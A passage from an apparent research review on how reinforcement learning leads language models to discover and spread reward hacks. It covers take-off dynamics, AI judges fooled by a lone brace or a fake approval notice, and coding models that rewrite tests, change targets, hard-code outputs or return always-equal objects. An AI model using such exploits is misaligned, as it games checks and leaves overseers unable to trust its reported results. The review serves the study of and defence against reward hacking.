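where $L$ is the steepest slope of the reward. For the hill in the earlier example, this gives at most 0.06, and the true loss is 0.005. For the spike, it gives 61, although the spike is only 10 high. The guarantee is useful for gradual rewards and says almost nothing about narrow peaks.

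These results make it harder to treat smoothing simply as a safeguard against exploits. A reward that is 1 in a small region and 0 elsewhere has no slope for a deterministic policy to follow. Averaging the reward over nearby points creates a slope, whether the small region contains the intended solution or an exploit.

### Flat and sharp optima in weight space

Training can also add noise to the policy's weights. In the version that Montenegro and colleagues study, the weights are randomly perturbed at the start of each trial, and the altered network then runs without further noise. The objective becomes the average reward of many slightly different networks, so it favours flat optima, where small changes to the weights barely reduce reward, over sharp ones. This disfavours exploits that work only within a narrow range of weights, even if they work across a wide range of actions.

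Small losses in each direction can add up in a network with many weights. Suppose an exploit earns 1.0 and honest work earns 0.8, and that the honest solution's reward is flat while the exploit's falls away as a bell curve of width 0.1 in some directions in weight space. With noise of width 0.01, each of those directions multiplies the exploit's average reward by 0.995. With 45 such directions, the exploit's average reward is no higher than that of honest work.

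If the honest solution has more sensitive directions than the exploit, the same noise favours the exploit. This seems quite possible for the coding agent, because submitting the same line of code for every task may use little of what the network has learned, while repairing unfamiliar bugs may depend on many weights working together.

The limited evidence from language models points the other way. It is mainly that Ackermann and colleagues' gradient penalty succeeded and that the reward surface around the "Nietzsche" agents is steep. Each result concerns a particular exploit in a small model, and sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled.

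Weight noise may also fail to suppress an exploit if the reward has no upper limit. Suppose training tests 1,000 altered networks, and 999 score 1 while one finds an exploit that scores 50. The average is about 1.05, so the exploiting network is almost 49 above it and the others are only 0.05 below. The next update moves strongly towards the exploiting network, which makes later samples more likely to find the exploit. A pass-or-fail reward limits this effect because no network can score more than 1.

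### Why language models are different

A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, and its output layer gives each token its own probability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that deterministic policies can be efficient in robotics, while language modelling still relies mainly on policies that sample. Noise in a robot's joints averages the reward over similar actions, because a robot aiming at one force will sometimes apply slightly more or less. Sampling tokens does not have the same effect, because a language model that gives "Nietzsche" a probability of 99.9% does not have to give "Kierkegaard" any particular share of the rest, however similar the two words are.

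The averaged reward for choosing one token is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of token $a$. This formula contains no distance between tokens and no noise width. If only one token earns the reward, moving all the probability to it earns the full amount. An exploit that is narrow in action therefore pays no penalty for its narrowness once the model has learned to choose it.

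Randomness can still make a long exploit unreliable. If an exploit requires 100 exact tokens and the model gives each correct one a probability of 99%, it produces the whole string about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it does so about 90% of the time. Training can raise these probabilities, just as it can shrink the noise in a robot's actions, so the unreliability may not last.

The values of discrete actions become jagged when designers place the actions in a continuous space. Jain and colleagues did this with a simulated recommender system that had 10,000 items. The policy output a list of numbers, and the system recommended the item whose description was closest to it. Neighbouring items could have very different values, which created many separate peaks. Ordinary language models do not choose tokens this way. For them, the main obstacle to finding a narrow exploit is the chance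 of sampling it, which depends on the model's initial probabilities, not on the width of a peak.

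## How a rare exploit is sampled and reinforced: theory and an experiment with AI judges

An exploit that the starting policy rarely produces (one with low propensity) may never appear during training. If it appears occasionally, each success changes the policy only slightly.

### Waiting for the first sample

If the propensity is $p$ and training draws $N$ samples, the chance that the exploit appears at least once is

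$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

A short experiment of 300 steps with 256 samples per step draws 76,800 samples. The table compares it with a much longer run, assuming the propensity does not change.

| Propensity | Chance of appearing in 76,800 samples | Expected appearances in a billion samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 54% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 7% | 1,000 |
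| 1 in a billion | 0.008% | 1 |

A small experiment would probably miss a one-in-a-million exploit that a large run would sample about a thousand times. Some exploits are too rare to find at either scale. If a particular string of twelve random letters earned the reward and the model could only guess, each guess would have a 1 in $26^{12}$ chance of being right, or about 1 in $10^{17}$.

### The slow start

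A model with only two options shows what happens once sampling begins. The policy uses the exploit with probability $p$ and works honestly otherwise. A single adjustable number $z$ sets that probability through the softmax formula, which for two options is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the exploit earns $\Delta$ more reward on average than honest work. The policy's average reward is then the honest reward plus $\Delta p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $\Delta p(1-p)$. A policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$ follows that slope:

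$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

One factor of $p$ appears because the policy seldom samples a rare exploit. The other appears because a given change in $z$ barely moves a probability that is close to zero. While $p$ is small, the solution is approximately

$$p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1-\eta\Delta\,p_0t},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability. This stays nearly flat for a long time and then shoots up near $t = 1/(\eta\Delta p_0)$. An exploit that is half as likely at the start takes about twice as long to take off.

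The next table solves the full equation for an exploit that starts at 0.1%, with $\eta\Delta$ set to 1.

| Probability of the exploit | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.2% | 501 |
| 1% | 905 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,013 |
| 90% | 1,026 |

Halfway to take-off, the exploit's frequency has only doubled, to 0.2%. The rise from 10% to 90% takes less than 3% of the total time. A developer who checked the policy at time 900 would see the exploit in less than 1% of attempts.

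GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which strengthens the update from a rare success but does not remove the delay. If honest work fails and the exploit is very rare, a group of eight responses will almost never contain more than one exploit. When a group contains one, that exploit's advantage (its rescaled distance above the group's average) is about 2.5, however rare exploits are. The number of groups with an exploit is still proportional to $p$, so the growth rate is still proportional to $p^2$. When all the responses fail, every reward equals the average and the group contributes nothing, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

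### Competition from honest work

With more than two options, training can favor a common good option over a rare better one. Suppose a policy finds an honest solution with reward 0.8 in 20% of its attempts, uses an exploit with reward 1 in 0.1%, and otherwise gets zero reward. If each option has its own adjustable score, the policy gradient changes that score in proportion to the option's probability times its reward above the average. The average here is 0.161, so the honest solution's score rises about 150 times as fast as the exploit's, and the exploit becomes less likely relative to the honest solution despite its higher reward.

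*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three options. When the best option starts with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations. When those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best option and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape. Learning can take even longer when a task has many linked states. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task in which the score of the best action keeps falling during an early phase of training.

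This kind of competition gives some support to the claim that policies learn honest skills before exploits. But it has nothing to do with smoothness, and it would equally favour a common exploit over a rare honest solution.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves, for more realistic policies, that training is slow when the policy's likely answers all earn similar rewards. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of those rewards to the power $-1/3$. In the two-option model the variance is $\Delta^2p(1-p)$, so a rare exploit adds little. The paper also proves that the same reward model can produce a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

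Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse tasks with one correct response. If the model gives that response probability $\alpha$ before reinforcement learning, the number of reward checks needed in training grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. In the worst case, that number grows exponentially with the length of the response. Rewarding each correct token avoids this exponential growth. For the twelve-letter string, checking after every letter would reduce the search from about $10^{17}$ attempts to at most 26 guesses per letter, or 312 in all. Their proofs concern a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns.

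*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles a fixed-string exploit. The researchers rewarded models for producing an exact quotation from the film *Forrest Gump* and measured how often each model produced it before and after training.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
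| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then improved rapidly. The models differ in size as well as in starting probability, but size does not explain the failure of Qwen3-8B, because the same model reached 100% after fine-tuning on examples had raised its starting probability to 42.8%. Partial credit also helped. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to nearly 50% when the reward measured how close the output was to the quotation.

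### Predicting which loophole a policy exploits

A real evaluator may have many flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether developers can predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. Their evaluators were AI judges, language models that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct answer. These judges sometimes accept worthless text, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a fake system notice with an instruction to approve the answer.

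An exploit earns reward only if the policy produces it, with probability $p$, and the judge accepts it, with probability $a$. Its exposure is the product $pa$, so a step with 256 samples yields $256pa$ rewarded exploits on average. Lyu and colleagues estimated $a$ for 14 patterns by submitting each one as the answer to 471 problems, and estimated $p$ from 4,000 samples of the starting policy.

Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy. This changed how likely each version was to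 produce a given pattern, while the judge's acceptance rates stayed fixed.

They then did 36 main runs of GRPO, each lasting 300 steps, with seven judges:

- 24 runs combined four judges, hard and easy problems, and the three versions of the policy.
- Nine runs tested three further judges on hard problems.
- Three runs used a policy without planted patterns.

They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test outputs that used it to fool the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

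Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate spread first in 6 of them, and the one with the highest propensity in 2. In five runs, the first pattern to spread had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity. Acceptance rates still helped predict which patterns would spread at all. When Lyu and colleagues compared exploited with unexploited patterns in the 24 core runs, the exploited pattern ranked higher on exposure 97% of the time and on acceptance rate 94% of the time.

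A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether it could be exploited. R1-Distill-Verifier classified 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model its developers built it from. But it accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, while the original model did so on 13%. On hard problems, all three versions of the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier, but only one exploited the original model. A much larger judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted the brace on 84.7% of problems but accepted almost none of the other patterns.

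None of the three runs without planted patterns showed exploitation. In a separate check with R1-Distill-Verifier, an unseeded policy produced only 5 of the patterns in 76,800 samples, and none spread.

### Onset and difficulty

Exploits with higher exposure also spread sooner. On logarithmic scales, the onset step fell with exposure at a slope of −1.03, close to the −1 that $1/p$ scaling predicts. On the fitted line, a pattern that initially earns two rewards per step spreads around step 140, and one that earns four spreads around step 70. By its onset step, the first pattern to spread had collected between 234 and 804 rewards, at 1.2 to 2.6 times its starting rate. In the two-option model, a pattern that grows from 2% to 7% appears at a similar multiple, about 1.75 times its starting rate on average.

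If the line held far outside the range of the data, the patterns in the unseeded policy would need more than 10,000 steps, or about 2.7 million samples, to spread. The lack of exploitation in 300 steps is therefore expected, even if a longer run would eventually produce it. The extrapolation may be too pessimistic, because Lyu and colleagues also found that planted patterns tend to fade unless the judge accepts them.

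All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even a pattern with 9.4 expected rewards per step did not spread. This is probably because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems, so a brace that passed 63% of the time did far better than average. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67% of responses, so the brace offered no advantage over an ordinary response. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference.

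Exploits are therefore most likely to spread on tasks where honest attempts usually fail. On the hardest tasks, there may be few honest successes to reinforce, so a policy may not learn honest skills first.

### Patches and later takeovers

Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before ten further runs. In four of these, a rule blocked one pattern, as a developer's patch might. Predictions based on exposure correctly identified the next exploit in three of the four. The prediction failed in the fourth, where the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the policy's ordinary responses, so using it offered little advantage. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally spread first, exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern.

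The other six runs used fine-tuning data with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. One pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher acceptance rate. In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure spread first.

In six runs across the whole study, a second pattern spread after the first. Exposure did not predict this later change, but in each case the judge accepted the second pattern more often. In one run, the brace spread at step 40 and was accepted on 69% of problems. "Thought process:" spread at step 50, was accepted on 86%, and had replaced the brace by step 300. Once an exploit fills most of each group, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's own acceptance rate, so only a pattern that is accepted more often can then spread.

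A policy can thus move from an easily found exploit to one with a higher reward, provided it still samples the better exploit. In another run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the outputs before it would have had an advantage, and the first exploit remained. Early success can therefore keep a policy from learning a better exploit, as it can with a better honest solution.

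The experiment gives good evidence that propensity matters, because the researchers changed it directly, but the setting was artificial. They used one small policy, short runs and known patterns. In the main runs, the patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. The runs with two patterns were closer to *Countdown-Code*, in which hacking returned during reinforcement learning when only about 1% of the earlier training examples contained it. Neither design shows how often exploits arise without such examples.

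### The dispute over the base model's reach

Researchers have debated the same limit in the search for good solutions. If reinforcement learning cannot find a correct proof that the base model almost never writes, it should also have trouble finding an equally rare exploit. Evidence that it can find such proofs therefore weakens the case that rarity protects against exploits.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In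 a separate training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly make a model more reliable at producing what it already could.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k counts correct answers reached by luck. When its researchers also required correct reasoning, the trained models did better than the base models at every $k$. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They read the base model's solutions to very hard problems and found at least one with valid reasoning for most of the problems. The objection matters less for exploits, because an exploit only needs to pass the check.

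Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted the individual problems that models solved in up to 16,384 attempts at each. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model trained with long reinforcement learning, solved 48 problems that its base model had missed but failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. Both solved another 2,388. They also point out that a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero. The texts it is likely to produce therefore depend on the number of attempts, and an exploit that is unlikely to appear in 256 samples may be very likely to appear in a million.

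In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that an overall fall in pass@k can hide new abilities. During ordinary training, their model learned to solve some problems it had failed 256 times at the start, but stopped being able to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

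That last result shows that a policy can move towards rare behaviour before it samples a success. Chen and colleagues gave every failed attempt a negative reward, without GRPO's comparison to the group's average. Making common failures less likely raises the probability of everything else. If common failures fell from 90% to 80% of outputs and the difference spread proportionally, every other output would become twice as likely. This applies to exploits as much as to correct solutions, although a one-in-a-million exploit would still have a probability of only two in a million.

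### Routes to behaviour that starts near zero

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph-search task that their base model never solved. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for variety or more precise credit for individual steps all failed. Adding easier versions of the task worked, without any change to the training algorithm.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit successfully on a family of programming puzzles with an invented syntax. A Qwen model with four billion weights had solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training it with ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test its program passed. This soon stopped helping, with under 1% of programs passing every test, but it gave them a better starting point for the next stage, in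 which they rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate then stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising suddenly, and the final model solved the whole family. The long plateau and late jump resemble the curve of the two-option model.

Partial credit does not always help, as the failures in the graph-search task show. When it does help, it could also guide a policy to an exploit. If a coding agent earned part of the reward for each test it disabled, it could learn to disable the tests one at a time, without first having to sample an attempt that disables them all.

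A few examples can have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues identified problems that their models solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, then applied GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. Lyu and colleagues likewise used fine-tuning data to introduce exploits.

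A trained model may still be able to produce a solution it has stopped using. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studied a number puzzle with several valid solutions and found that reinforcement learning mainly made the model less likely to produce the opening steps of the alternatives, though it could still complete them. Interventions aimed at those opening steps restored up to 38% of the solution coverage without lowering first-attempt accuracy. If exploits behave similarly, a model that has stopped using one may still be able to carry it out once the prompt leads it to start.

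Improving at each step can also let a model reach long solutions that were previously inaccessible, because the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length (*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, 2026). A ten-step chain succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts if each step works half the time, and about one time in three if each works 90% of the time.

Many steps in a complicated exploit use ordinary skills. To alter its tests, a coding agent may need to find files, read permissions, edit code and interpret error messages. Training on honest tasks rewards all of these skills, so it could make the exploit several hundred times more likely before the agent has earned any reward from it. An audit of the starting policy would miss that increase.

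## Coding experiments with a planted loophole

Training on honest tasks can enable a policy to reach an exploit, but it also makes the policy better at earning reward without one. Several research groups have studied how these effects compete by planting a loophole in a coding task. The model can earn full reward by solving the task or by using the loophole, and a separate check, not used in training, shows which it did.

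### An arithmetic game with an editable test

In *Countdown-Code*, the model must combine a few numbers, using each once, to reach a target. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second holds the test. The model returns both files, so it can rewrite the test to accept anything, or change the target. The reward depends mainly on whether the returned test passes. For auditing, the researchers also check each answer against the original numbers and target.

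Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion weights trained using GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though each run drew more than 100,000 samples and replacing one short function would have earned full reward on every problem.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on worked examples before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples, and the researchers kept the 15,599 whose tests passed, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked to when it could not find a solution.

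Three of the models that had resisted hacking have 7 or 8 billion weights. After the fine-tuning, all three still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to hack within about 100 steps, and their hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

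Those two runs of Qwen2.5-7B had the same network design, problems, reward and loophole, so smoothness does not explain the difference between them. The 190 hacks mainly changed how likely the policy was to try the loophole, and that determined whether training found it.

A further experiment used 2,000 examples and varied the share that were hacks between 5%, 10% and 20%. Hacking generally appeared sooner when the share was larger. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a hacking rate near 80% at every share. Two small Qwen models levelled off at about 19% and 40% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and between 45% and 52% at the larger shares.

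Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on the original data, even though that data contained more hacks than the 5% dose, which has only 100. The share of hacks therefore seems to matter more here than their number, unlike in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues. But the original data also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, so the model may have had a better alternative to hacking. The result for Qwen2.5-3B is consistent with this explanation. It hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning with no examples, but only 19% after the 5% dose. Training on mostly honest examples can apparently reduce hacking even when some of the examples are hacks.

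The two routes also led to different hacks. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen examples, replaced the test in almost every hack. Qwen2.5-3B had seen no examples and never changed the test. In one problem, it was given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57. It tried several sums, settled on 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175, and changed the target to 175.

Changing the target is the more complex exploit as a function of the problem, because the model has to compute a new number each time, while replacing the test takes the same few words on every problem. A preference for simple functions would therefore favour replacing the test. After attempting the arithmetic and getting it wrong, Qwen2.5-3B instead changed the target, which was the exploit closest to what it already did.

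### Why a reusable exploit spreads

A policy is more likely to learn an exploit that works on many problems than one that works on a single problem, because each success makes the policy more likely to try the exploit elsewhere. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied how exploits spread across problems, using 325 training runs under 33 recipes, each of which specified the starting model, the order of the problems and the training settings. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, and the problems were about 1,000 exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming.

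There were two loopholes. In one, the prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not its code, and the model could supply its own version. In the other, the prompt included a few example tests, and a program that passed only those still earned full reward, so the model could list the expected outputs instead of computing them. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the samples were hacks.

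The hacking rate before training did not determine the onset. A policy that hacked more often at the start could take considerably longer to reach 50%. The same starting policy also had very different onsets when the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of samples changed, and onsets varied even between runs with identical settings. These results are compatible with the finding by Lyu and colleagues that exposure predicts which exploit spreads first, because they compared exploits within the same run, which share the same settings and chance variation.

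Hacking began earlier when more samples were taken per problem. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a better chance of discovering a rare hack, but GRPO's rescaling of rewards may also contribute. A lone success has an advantage of about 2.5 in a group of eight, 3.8 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Averaged over all the samples in a step, a rare exploit is therefore reinforced about twice as strongly in groups of 64 as in groups of 16, even if it makes up the same share of the samples.

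With the second loophole, two kinds of wrong program could earn full reward. Some used a plausible but faulty algorithm that happened to work on the displayed examples, and others plainly hard-coded the expected outputs. At first, faulty algorithms were relatively common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate.

A faulty algorithm for colouring a grid doesn't help with a problem about text, but hard-coding the expected outputs works on both. This set had 950 problems and a step normally used 16, so each problem came up about seven times in a 400-step run. A trick that fits one problem could therefore earn reward in about seven steps, while hard-coding could earn it in all 400.

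Spectral bias comes from the same carry-over between inputs, so hard-coding should be among the patterns a smooth network learns fastest. The skills needed to solve problems legitimately also carry over between problems, but less completely.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator based on this spread from one problem to another. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It also uses estimates of how an outcome on one problem shifts those probabilities on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the larger model's median onset under eight recipes, with an average error of 11%. The error for one recipe was exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached the threshold.

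The simulator also ranked problems by how much hacking each one increased hacking on the others. The program shown for the top-ranked problem listed the answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for everything else. The team used the simulator to help choose four problem orders, which delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average compared with four standard orders. Starting with easy problems was worse than many alternatives, perhaps because it left the hard problems, where correct solutions are scarce, until the end.

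Hacking can also spread beyond the training tasks. *Countdown-Code* trained models on the arithmetic game, then tested three of them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, with up to three tests visible. An AI monitor judged what share of the programs that passed the visible tests were cheats. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after reinforcement learning. The typical cheat was to hard-code the visible answers, which the models had not learned from the arithmetic game. The fine-tuning examples could explain part of the rise, but Qwen3-8B went from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning itself contributed.

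### Competition from honest reward

How soon a policy starts using a loophole also depends on how much reward it can get by solving the problems as intended. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems and allowed them to overwrite the test function. Both models tried to overwrite it from the first step, but they wrote new tests with real checks, which their own programs failed.

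These attempts earned little, and after about ten steps the models tried to solve the problems instead, mostly without success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time using statements that only print a result and so cannot fail. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%. The same three phases appeared in all five runs of each model.

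Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the middle phase taught the models what a passing output looks like. Another possible explanation for the retreat is that a rewritten test that checks the result is almost the same program as one that only prints it, so updates that discouraged the first probably discouraged the second as well. If so, generalization between similar actions did protect, for about 15 steps, against an exploit that required a narrow range of actions.

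Wu and Tang then varied the supply of honest reward by limiting the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update to between 10 and 50 out of 256 samples. Lower limits made the honest phase shorter. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of the easier problems, still did.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a similar competition in a writing task rather than a coding one. Llama-3.2-1B wrote short texts that had to follow stated rules, such as using no commas. Without telling the model, the researchers added a bonus for the word "silver". The post is the company's own account of its experiments and also promotes its training service. It mentions no repeat runs for most settings.

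| How the rules counted | Reward from the rules | Step at which half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All had to hold at once | Stuck near zero | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule was enough | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| All counted, with partial credit | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven counted, with partial credit | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

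The word "silver" spread fastest when the rules were impossible to satisfy, and slowest when the model could still improve at following them. Forbidding the letter "v", which "silver" contains, also encouraged the hack, because so many ordinary words contain it that the honest reward became harder to raise.

Very easy rules also sped up the hack, whereas Lyu and colleagues saw no exploit spread on easy problems. An exploit that fooled Lyu's judges replaced a correct answer and earned no more than a correct answer would. "Silver" instead added a bonus to a text that might already be perfect, and once every text was perfect, only the bonus distinguished them. Easy tasks therefore protect only against exploits that cannot earn more than a correct answer.

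Prime Intellect also varied how rare the rewarded word was, in a task that asked for a story about an ancient forest and had no other rules. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. A word 25 times as rare took about four times as long, a much smaller slowdown than the take-off formula predicts.

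"Tuesday", the rarest word, started at 0.16% and had reached 48% when training stopped at step 100. The company concludes that rare exploits spread more slowly but that none is too rare to spread. This goes beyond the evidence, because the starting figure for "Tuesday" probably rests on a single appearance (all the starting percentages are multiples of 1/640), and the experiment included no word that the model would produce only once in a million stories.

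### What a model learns before it hacks

A model can have a low hacking rate even after changes that make hacking more likely. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competition problems with an incomplete set of tests. A program could pass the tests without solving the problem by exiting early, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or adding a settings file that alters the test report. The model saw only the problem statement, with no hint of these weaknesses.

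During training, the researchers repeatedly showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether some mechanism could let it pass the test but fail the task. Two AI judges scored the answers. The model's assessments of correctness crossed the chosen threshold at step 27, its predictions about the test at step 47, and its explanations of exploits at step 103. Hacking stayed at or above 25% of attempts from step 164 and later levelled off near 65%.

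These scores predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate alone did. Among checkpoints where the model hacked less than 5% of the time, the hacking rate 20 steps later averaged 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores. Beigi and colleagues also removed the patterns of internal activity associated with high scores. This cut hacking by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%.

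The model used the exploit at least occasionally well before it could reliably explain it, so the order of the thresholds does not prove that understanding came first. In one of the paper's examples, from step 40, the model wrote a program that returns an always-equal object, and its reasoning treated this as a proper solution. At that point it described 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct. By step 200 it described only 14% that way and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. Early rewards may have produced both the understanding and the later rise in hacking.

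Once learned, the exploit was easy to bring back. At step 180, the researchers switched a copy of the model to a complete set of tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% in 20 steps, but the model's ability to explain the exploits hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps after the switch, hacking passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Most of the original delay therefore came from finding and establishing the behaviour, and training on the complete tests did not bring that delay back. In other copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, and the model switched to the remaining one.

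### When training misses the loophole

Some models missed their loophole completely. The most striking case is Llama 3.1 8B, which never hacked in *Countdown-Code*, even after fine-tuning on examples of hacks. But an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B hacked in about 48% of attempts when Beigi and colleagues trained it on their competition problems. It also learned to hack in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, both when the prompt described the tricks and when the model had earlier trained on documents about them. When the prompt described the tricks, forbidding them delayed and reduced their use but didn't stop it. Llama's architecture therefore doesn't prevent it from learning such exploits, so its failure in *Countdown-Code* must come from the task or from how the researchers trained the model.

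Model size can also affect the hacking rate. In Beigi's experiments, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights ended with a rate of 8%, while versions with 7 and 14 billion reached 48% and 65%. The smallest model was also poor at explaining the exploits, so it may have lacked the skill to write them. Nothing suggests that the exploits were too jagged for it to represent.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports the most persistent failure to get models to hack. The non-profit research group assembled about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own flawed checker, and hints in the problem descriptions made it possible, in principle, to work out the flaw. The group trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights under many settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the slow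 rise in measured hacking was spurious, because it included genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that weak tests had missed.

A fine-tuning experiment helped separate models' ability to find exploits from their inclination to use them. The group trained models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

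The group later released *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on tens of thousands of documents about reward hacking, including nearly 3,000 about these particular checkers. With a prompt that requested hacking and described the flaw, it exploited 2.1% of problems, compared with 0.9% for the original model. Its exploits were concentrated in the same three kinds that were already most common in the original model, so the documents mostly strengthened existing tendencies. Under GRPO, it came to exploit nearly every problem within tens of steps when those three kinds were common among the training problems, but not when they were scarce.

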